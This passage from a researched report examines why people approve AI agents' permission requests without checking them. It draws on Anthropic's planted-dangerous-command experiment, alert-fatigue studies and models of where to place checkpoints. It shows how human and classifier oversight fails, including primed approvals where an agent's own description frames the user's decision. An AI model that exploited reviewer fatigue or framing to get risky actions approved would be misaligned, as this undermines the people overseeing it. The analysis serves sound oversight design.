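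These were 13 volunteers at one hospital, and nobody has measured attention directly in the larger trials. Inattention is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the Argentine result. Studies of double-checking provide better evidence, because researchers watched how people checked as well as whether they did.

### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse separately compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose, without telling the other what to expect. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other the answer, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying, "This is five milligrams of morphine. Can you check it?" The second nurse then tends to look for signs that the answer is right.

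In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required independent checks for 3,563 of the doses the observers saw, and it included a flow chart explaining how to do them. The nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5 percent of these doses, but only 36 checks, or 1 percent, were independent.

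The required checks made no detectable difference to the error rate, which was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These rates are so high because Westbrook and colleagues counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, including many minor ones, but excluded timing errors. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

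Nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check or not, so they may have skipped the second check for simple doses. That would make double-checking look less useful than it is. The comparison also relies on only 231 doses with a missing or incomplete check. Still, the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, and a large benefit would probably have shown up.

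Optional checks, however, were associated with fewer errors. Policy did not require a second nurse for another 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one for 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the difference remained after adjustment. Almost all of these checks were primed too, so priming alone can't explain why the mandatory checks failed. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests that many asked because they were unsure. A colleague who knows that a nurse is unsure about a dose has a reason to look closely. Alternatively, nurses may have asked for checks when they had more time, and the extra time may have reduced the errors.

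*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), an article calling for an end to mandatory double-checking, describes an experiment comparing single checks with truly independent double checks. Westbrook's team tested both with 82 nurses, who prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3 percent of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7 percent.

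This is a real improvement, but if the checks had been fully independent, with each nurse having a 66.3 percent chance of catching any error, the two together would have caught nearly 89 percent. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to see, so both nurses miss them. The nurses also seem to have made less effort when they knew someone else would check, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. For these nurses, a double check was not significantly better than a single one (67 percent against 73). Experienced nurses caught 63.2 percent of errors with a single check and 82.5 percent with a double check.

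The wider literature doesn't settle whether double checks prevent harm. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined harm to patients. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) that a second signature doesn't show that the second nurse checked independently, so records don't help much either.

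Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, researchers found no increase in errors or deaths. She wants nurses to decide when they need a second opinion. The Sydney results for optional checks support this, but her experiment suggests that independent checks by experienced nurses are worth keeping for the most dangerous medicines, because catching one more error could save a life.

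### Checklists in Ontario

Surgical checklists raise the same problem on a larger scale. At set points during an operation, the team pauses to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after teams began using a checklist. Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, then adopted checklists under a government policy. In 2014, David Urbach and his colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of these hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, and neither change was statistically significant.

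The hospitals had reported using the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety specialist, replied that it had probably failed because teams weren't really using it. Other critics objected that three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they worked. There could also still be a worthwhile benefit, since the data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase.

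Leape may be right, because ticking a box is easy and the Sydney nurses complied with their policy in much the same superficial way. But his reply makes it difficult for any study to count against checklists, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on misuse. A government deciding whether to require a checklist needs to know what happens when ordinary teams are ordered to use it. In Ontario, requiring one changed very little, at least in the first three months.

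### Having an answer of one's own

A good read-back is close to an independent check because the sender has settled on the answer before the receiver repeats it. A primed double check is less independent because the second nurse hears the answer before looking at the syringe.

The same difference applies to AI agents. A user who wanted a coach ticket can compare an agent's read-back with that wish. But when a coding agent asks to delete a folder and says it contains only temporary files, the user may have no opinion about the folder until the agent provides one, so the approval is a primed check. For an independent check, the user would have to decide which folders are disposable before seeing the request, or inspect the folder without relying on the agent's description. Either would take extra time, and nurses told Westbrook's team that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

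## When do people approve without checking?

People tend to approve an AI agent's requests without checking them when the requests come often, are nearly always harmless and interrupt other work. The most direct evidence is an experiment that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in August 2026. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session, and 86 percent approved it.

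Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of all permission prompts. A perfect reviewer could have an even higher approval rate, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

### Why attention fades

The most familiar cause of consent fatigue is habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring." In the survey, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people don't always notice their own habits.

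Habits can also carry over from one kind of request to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licences. Users may therefore approve an agent's prompt automatically, even on the first day, if it looks like a dialog they routinely accept elsewhere.

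When errors are rare, checking takes a lot of time for each error it catches. In the hospital laboratories, read-back took about six minutes of telephone time per corrected error. Suppose a developer spends as long on each permission prompt as a read-back took there (12.8 seconds), and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer would have to read for more than three and a half hours to find that command. This could still be worthwhile if the command would erase a company's database, but the developer gains nothing from reading the other 999.

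Past success also builds trust, and some of that trust is reasonable. A developer who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row has learned something about the agent, but less than they may think. If one request in 20 were bad, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of seeing 50 good ones in a row. A good record with routine commands is also weak evidence about a new kind of command.

Reasonable trust is hard to distinguish from habituation by watching what people approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects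 fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, mainly because reviewers left fewer comments. But reviewers have less to say about good code, so comments would also have fallen if the agents had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality, so their results don't rule out that the reviewers were right to approve more.

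Finally, people may approve without checking because prompts interrupt their work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to reorganise a program's login code. This one task can set off dozens of prompts, and each pulls the developer away from their own work. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time. Another said they often approve requests without much thought because they are rushing to finish something. Similarly, clinicians in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describe quickly dismissing alerts that pop up when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it for a different purpose.

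These causes usually operate together, but one study of medical alerts separated two explanations, desensitisation and overload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for instance to offer a flu vaccine, and about 1,000 warnings about drug allergies and interactions. If people become desensitised to an alert, a new one should work well at first and then lose its effect, whereas overloaded people should respond less when they get more alerts at once, especially uninformative ones.

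The results for reminders supported overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But they did not become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders over the following months. A similar decline was harder to test for with the drug warnings, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them and so had little room to become less responsive.

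Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in ways the records don't capture. Still, if the pattern holds for agents, users approve without checking mainly because they see many prompts that tell them nothing new. Even an experienced user might then read an unusual prompt carefully.

### Warnings that people heed

Older research on phones and browsers shows that people ignore some security messages almost completely and take others seriously. In 2011, a person installing an app on an Android phone first saw a list of the permissions the app requested, such as sending text messages. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of the online group correctly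 answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, so getting the other 83 percent to read the list would not have been enough to ensure that they understood it.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found much better results for browser warnings, using data from more than 25 million warnings shown during normal browsing in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often people ignored a warning and continued to the website. An SSL warning means the browser could not verify the site's identity.

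| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Design probably explains part of the gap between the browsers' SSL warnings. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had "untrusted" in its title. Firefox also remembered when a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome showed the same warning at every visit, which may have taught its users to ignore it. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice stand out, and in a field experiment the share of people who heeded it rose by nearly 30 percentage points.

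Firefox also required three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much. Of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox, 84 percent also made the third. They seem to have decided before the last click, so adding an "Are you sure?" to an agent's prompt might achieve little.

The data also show signs of fatigue. Chrome's most common SSL error was a certificate from an unknown issuer. People ignored 82 percent of those warnings, and did so within 1.7 seconds about half the time. Warnings about expired certificates were about a third as common, and people ignored only 57 percent of them and took longer to do it.

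A warning's accuracy probably matters at least as much as its design. Nearly all the warnings about harmful and fake sites were correct, whereas many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes by a website's owner. People were much more likely to heed the warnings that were usually right. An agent's permission prompts are at a disadvantage because a basic permission system asks about every command of a certain type, most of which are fine, while a browser warns only when it has detected something suspicious.

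Users click through warnings less often than is sometimes claimed. In field data for 2013, they clicked through 33 percent of SSL warnings in one browser and 70 percent in the other. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90 percent without reading them, and some laboratory tests of older browsers did produce such figures.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on permission prompts. Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked for approval before running commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour, and they worked in an environment built for the study instead of on their own projects.

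Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could happen. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command. Anthropic then ran the same 1,053 commands through auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) decides instead of the user.

The testers refused 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. The remaining 110 got past both.

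The testers were therefore not much use as a backup. They refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5 percent of the 116 it missed. The missed commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too, although this rests on only six refusals. If both the classifier and a tester had needed to approve each command, together they would have caught 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

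Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like consent fatigue, but Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline may be due to which testers remained rather than to a change in their attention.

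Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures. Even early on, about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. If everyone had stayed as alert as the early group, the overall catch rate would have been about 17 percent instead of 13.6. The testers may have picked up the habit of approving from other software, or felt that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. Some may have read the command and not understood it. The experiment recorded only the decision, so it can't distinguish inattention from poor judgement. Felt and colleagues could make that distinction because they asked people what the permissions meant.

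### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic presents the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and linked it to approval fatigue. But if most requests are good, users who check carefully will also approve most of them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 percent.

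Suppose four people each review 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous request | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | Approved | 0 of 999 | 100% |
| Perfect | Refused | 0 of 999 | 99.9% |
| Fussy, but misses the danger | Approved | 30 of 999 | 97.0% |
| Fussy, and spots the danger | Refused | 29 of 999 | 97.0% |

The two fussy reviewers match the 97 percent that Anthropic reports, despite their opposite catch rates. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

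approval rate = 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

If *f* stays the same, going from catching nothing to catching everything lowers the approval rate by only *b*, which here is a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary variation in how often people refuse harmless requests would hide a change that small.

Users approve about 97 percent of commands, so they refuse about 30 in every 1,000. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, at least 29 of those refusals would be of harmless commands. People have reasons other than danger to refuse. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Alternatively, dangerous commands may be more common than one in 1,000. If they made up 3 percent of the total, users with a 97 percent approval rate could be refusing every dangerous command and approving every harmless one.

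The rise from 93 to 97 percent is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless between the two posts, but the agent may also have become better at proposing commands they wanted.

Researchers have long seen this problem with drug alerts. In Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts. Experts who checked the patients' records judged 29 to 100 percent of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. An override might be appropriate because, for example, the patient had taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often at a group of primary care practices. Even for them, 68 percent of the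 sampled overrides were appropriate. The remaining third could be dangerous, with risks including sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

Reviewers could likewise check a sample of the agent commands people approved and judge which approvals were mistakes. But if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to check about 100,000 to find 100 dangerous ones. Planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, is much more efficient because the researchers know the right answer in advance. With 1,053 testers, chance could plausibly shift the catch rate by only about two percentage points in either direction.

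A reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command, so a catch rate should be read alongside a false alarm rate. Anthropic's article does not report how many ordinary commands the testers refused. The earlier post reports that the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on commands from the company's own staff, so its high catch rate does not come from blocking everything.

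### Switching the prompts off

Many users no longer see most of the prompts. Claude Code lets them write rules that allow certain commands to run without asking, and Anthropic reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had done so by June 2026. Five percent of these rules allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

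62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These figures are better evidence that people find the prompts burdensome than the approval rate is, because users went out of their way to avoid them. The users weren't necessarily reckless. Several practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they relax when the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and turning off the prompts there is sensible.

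Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that uses past approvals to learn which requests to allow automatically. A user who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or running late. If the software treats those clicks as a preference, it will keep allowing requests that the user may not have considered.

### Do people read plans more carefully?

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. They may well, since a plan comes at a natural break, before the work starts, and is usually in plain language.

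But users often reject plans for reasons other than danger. A plan to add a search page to a website has to specify where the page goes, which tools to use and what to leave for later, and the user may prefer something else. The user may also think of a new requirement while reading. Rejecting the plan is then a normal part of deciding what to build.

A plan also bundles many decisions, so users have more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to each decision 3 percent of the time, the same rate as for single commands. If each plan contained 16 independent decisions, the user would object to at least one decision in 39 percent of plans. Real decisions are not independent, and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains, but this example shows that the gap between 3 and 39 percent could arise even if users check plans no more carefully than single commands.

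A rejection suggests that the user read at least part of the plan. Users might still miss a dangerous step, and Anthropic reports no experiment that tested this by planting one in a plan.

### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The artificial setting is the main reason to doubt the testers' catch rate. Deleting every file would be a disaster on a developer's own computer but only a minor nuisance in a disposable study environment. The testers also had a task to complete, and refusing a command might have delayed it.

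Research on browser warnings suggests that laboratory experiments make people look more careless than they are. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment in which 53 percent of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did. In another experiment, 80 percent ignored a Firefox SSL warning, and nearly half of the participants later said they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In the field, 33 percent ignored a similar warning.

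The gap between 80 and 33 percent gives a rough idea of how large the distortion could be. If Anthropic's setting inflated approvals in the same proportion, developers working on their own projects would approve about 36 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 86. Their catch rate would then be about 64 percent, much higher than measured but still below the classifier's. The true correction could be smaller or larger, and the wording of the Firefox warning also changed between the two measurements.

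Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, and the experiment compared auto mode with the alternative Anthropic wanted users to give up. Having the vendor record the decisions helps, but it doesn't remove the concern about which commands Anthropic chose to test, and the article doesn't list them. A classifier designed to block destructive commands should do well when the danger is obvious from the text, but it can do much worse when it isn't. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks in one test set still ended in harm with auto mode on.

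Outside reaction has focused more on the classifier than on the people. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He notes that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in web pages and files.

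Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. The closest comparison is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the agent should have done. People who decided on each action individually approved 40.3 percent of these, so they caught about 60 percent.

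Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake either, so an artificial setting alone does not lower the catch rate to 14 percent. Other differences probably matter more. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants saw were bad, they made only 18 decisions, and supervising the agent was their task rather than an interruption to it. The bad actions also differed in kind, and some may have been easier to recognise. Still, the higher catch rate is what one would expect if the rarity of bad actions and competing work are major causes of unchecked approvals. It also means that people's catch rate is not limited to 13.6 percent.

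### Are some people reliable approvers?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6 percent average doesn't show whether everyone catches about one in seven or a careful minority catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. The difference matters to anyone who already checks every command. In its earlier post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for these users, because they would be replacing their own judgement with software that sometimes makes mistakes.

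People's own accounts of how careful they are can be unreliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, but in answer to another question only 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully. A third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default, so some people evidently count skimming as close attention.

People who carefully check one part of an agent's work don't always check the rest. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. This may be a sensible way to divide their effort if the actions are harmless, such as reading ordinary files. But reviewing the code afterwards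 cannot undo a command that has already deleted data or sent a password to another computer, and the finished code may not show that the command ran.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear about incidents and to tire of prompts, so knowing about incidents probably isn't the cause. But the finding gives little reason to hope that warning developers about the risks will be enough to make them read each prompt.

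## How often should an agent ask?

How often an agent should ask depends mainly on how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone can repair them. If it asks at every step, the person it acts for spends the time the agent was supposed to save and may stop reading the requests. If it asks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. For example, an agent that enters the wrong hotel dates will then book flights and a taxi to match.

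When time is the only cost, researchers can calculate a good compromise. Fatigue and irreversible harm make the answer much less certain.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as filling a grocery cart and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks the participants checked only the final result, and seven of the eight disliked working that way. Checking every step did not appeal either, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves.

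Most participants dealt with mistakes in the same way. To confirm the result, they first compared the final screen with what they had expected. If something looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by reading through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then corrected the agent by telling it how to fix that step, and waited while it redid the work from there.

The agents' most common error was a mismatch between the description of a step and what happened on the screen. In one case the list of actions read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. Anyone who checked only the description would have approved the wrong date. Participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of the 40 trials, sometimes because it was unclear what counted as one, as when an agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links.

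### The expected-time formula

Zhou and colleagues use this cycle to decide where to put checkpoints, which are confirmation steps partway through a task. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next ask after step *j*. If every step takes the same time to check and redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

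where the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- *C* is the time the user takes to confirm at a checkpoint;
- *P* is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is correct;
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that the first mistake is in step *m*;
- *D*, *F* and *R* are the times to inspect one step, explain the fix and redo one step;
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end under the best schedule.

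The user always spends *C* on the check. If there is no mistake, the agent carries on from step *j*. Otherwise, the user inspects the steps one by one up to the first mistake, at step *m*, and explains the fix. The agent then redoes steps *m* to *j*. The calculation resumes from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be correct, because the redone steps can go wrong again. The formula omits the time for the first attempt at each step, which is the same under any schedule.

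Zhou and colleagues find the best schedule by working backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the only option is to ask at the end. With two steps left, the agent can ask after the next step or after both, and these options are easy to compare because the result for the last step is already known. They continue this way to the start of the task, keeping the best option at each point. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, but this method needs to evaluate only 136 combinations of starting point and next checkpoint. It can also ignore *F*, because somebody has to explain each fix no matter when the mistake is found.

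### A two-step example

Take a task with two steps, set *C*, *D* and *R* to 1 and leave out *F*. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8.

Start with the last step, and call its expected time *x*. The check costs 1. There is a 0.2 chance of a mistake, which costs 1 to inspect and 1 to redo and leaves the user where they started:

*x* = 1 + 0.2(2 + *x*), so *x* = 1.75.

If the agent asks after each step, both steps cost this much and the total is 3.5.

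If it asks only at the end, there are three possibilities after the check. Both steps are correct with probability 0.64, and the task is finished. The first step is wrong with probability 0.2, so the user inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and everything starts again. With probability 0.16 only the second step is wrong. The user then inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and the last step still needs its 1.75. Calling the total *z*:

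*z* = 1 + 0.2(3 + *z*) + 0.16(3 + 1.75) = 2.36 + 0.2*z*, so *z* = 2.95.

Asking once is therefore cheaper. If each step succeeds only half the time, the order reverses:

| | Success rate 0.8 | Success rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Last step alone | *x* = 1 + 0.2(2 + *x*) = 1.75 | *x* = 1 + 0.5(2 + *x*) = 4 |
| Ask after each step | 2 × 1.75 = 3.5 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Ask once at the end | *z* = 1 + 0.2(3 + *z*) + 0.16(4.75) = 2.95 | *z* = 1 + 0.5(3 + *z*) + 0.25(7) = 8.5 |

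These totals are for an agent that keeps the same schedule after a mistake. The two schedules have equal totals when the success rate is about 0.62.

Longer tasks follow the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues calculated checkpoint schedules for a 16-step image-editing task. When each step had a success rate of 70 percent or less, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. At 99 percent, it had only the final one. When they made four middle steps less reliable than the rest, the checkpoints clustered there.

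### Do checkpoints save time in practice?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54 percent), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

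Almost all of the time saved came from early mistakes. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and by about 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, they added 4.5 percent, because the user had spent time confirming correct work.

The overall figure probably overstates the benefit of checkpoints, because every trial in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates in the study (87.5 to 93 percent per step), about a third of tasks would contain no mistakes. If checkpoints slowed those tasks by the same 4.5 percent, the average time saving would be closer to 7 or 8 percent. People might also like checkpoints less if they rarely found anything wrong.

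The exact position of checkpoints seems to matter less than their number. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedules to random placement. The best random policy used about as many checkpoints and was only slightly slower. This helps designers, who rarely know the success rate of each step. However, the simulated steps were all equally reliable, and position should matter more when a few steps cause most of the failures.

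Agents have also improved. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), agents read suppliers' quotes, calculated costs and chose the cheapest acceptable supplier, making no mistakes in 1,920 steps. The steps were easy, but the formula would recommend a single check at the end for an agent this reliable. The argument for asking earlier then depends on factors the formula leaves out.

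### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that users find every mistake they look for. Extra checkpoints are useful only if the user can and does check. In the two-step example, a user who approves everything spends two units of time if the agent asks twice and one if it asks once, but 36 percent of the tasks end with a mistake either way.

It also leaves out fatigue. It assumes that a check takes as long and works as well after fifty requests as at the start, but testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

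The most serious omission is irreversible harm. In this model, a mistake only wastes time because the agent can always go back and redo the step. That holds for a shopping cart before payment, but not for an e-mail sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

Finally, the calculation assumes the starting point is correct, so the agent never has a reason to ask before its first step. But an agent that has misunderstood the instruction is already wrong by then. Since early mistakes are the most worth catching, a read-back of the instruction may be a better use of the user's time than any later checkpoint.

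### Can more asking make an agent less safe?

Asking more often can weaken oversight if each request uses up attention that a later, more dangerous one will need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or deserving refusal. A program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, so lowering the threshold produced more requests.

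The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a fixed capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 percent:

reliability after *n* requests = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − capacity).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80 percent of dangerous actions after 35 requests and only 20 percent after 65.

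Dangerous actions can therefore get through in two ways. If the program asks too little, it allows some of them itself, and if it asks too much, the tired reviewer approves them. The safest setting in the simulation lay between these extremes:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions missed at that setting | Dangerous actions missed when asking about everything |
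|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

None of these results is based on measurements of real people. Turan chose the shape and steepness of the decline, and says that the peak in safety follows from that choice. If reviewers caught the same share of dangerous actions no matter how many requests they had seen, asking about every action would never be less safe than asking about only some.

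The simulation's other assumptions are also unrealistic. Its reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas about five in six of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, though a real one might after a break. Two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, while most real requests are harmless. The program's risk scores were also poor, which is why so many dangerous actions got through even at the best setting. A designer should therefore not treat 64 or 72 percent as a target.

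Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They trained software to divide a series of images between itself and a person whose accuracy depends on how many images they have already judged. In their model, accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. They took the curve from psychological research but also simulated the people.

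*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning, so the later readings produced more false alarms. Someone who rubber-stamps an agent's requests makes the opposite error, approving actions that should be stopped. The result shows that performance can change a good deal within hours, but it does not support the assumption that tired people let more danger through.

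Mou and colleagues also identified nine people whose accuracy at labelling everyday images dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, even though they had passed attention checks. Because these people were selected for getting worse, they don't show that people get worse on average. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts how much work to send a person based on how often they have recently been right, without assuming a particular fatigue curve. That would be hard to copy for an agent's permission prompts, because the software seldom receives feedback on whether an approval was correct.

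Fatigue is still a good reason to avoid pointless requests. Under any of these models, removing them reduces safety only a little, but whether it is safe to remove requests about dangerous actions depends on how tired the reviewer is.

### Weighing the stakes

An older approach decides about each action separately. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mails and offered to put meetings in the calendar. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. It could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead, and it chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For going ahead, this is

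*p* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting if the user does not).

The other two options have formulas of the same form. Together, the formulas usually give two thresholds for *p*. The program does nothing when *p* is below the lower threshold, asks when *p* is between the two, and acts when *p* is above the higher one.

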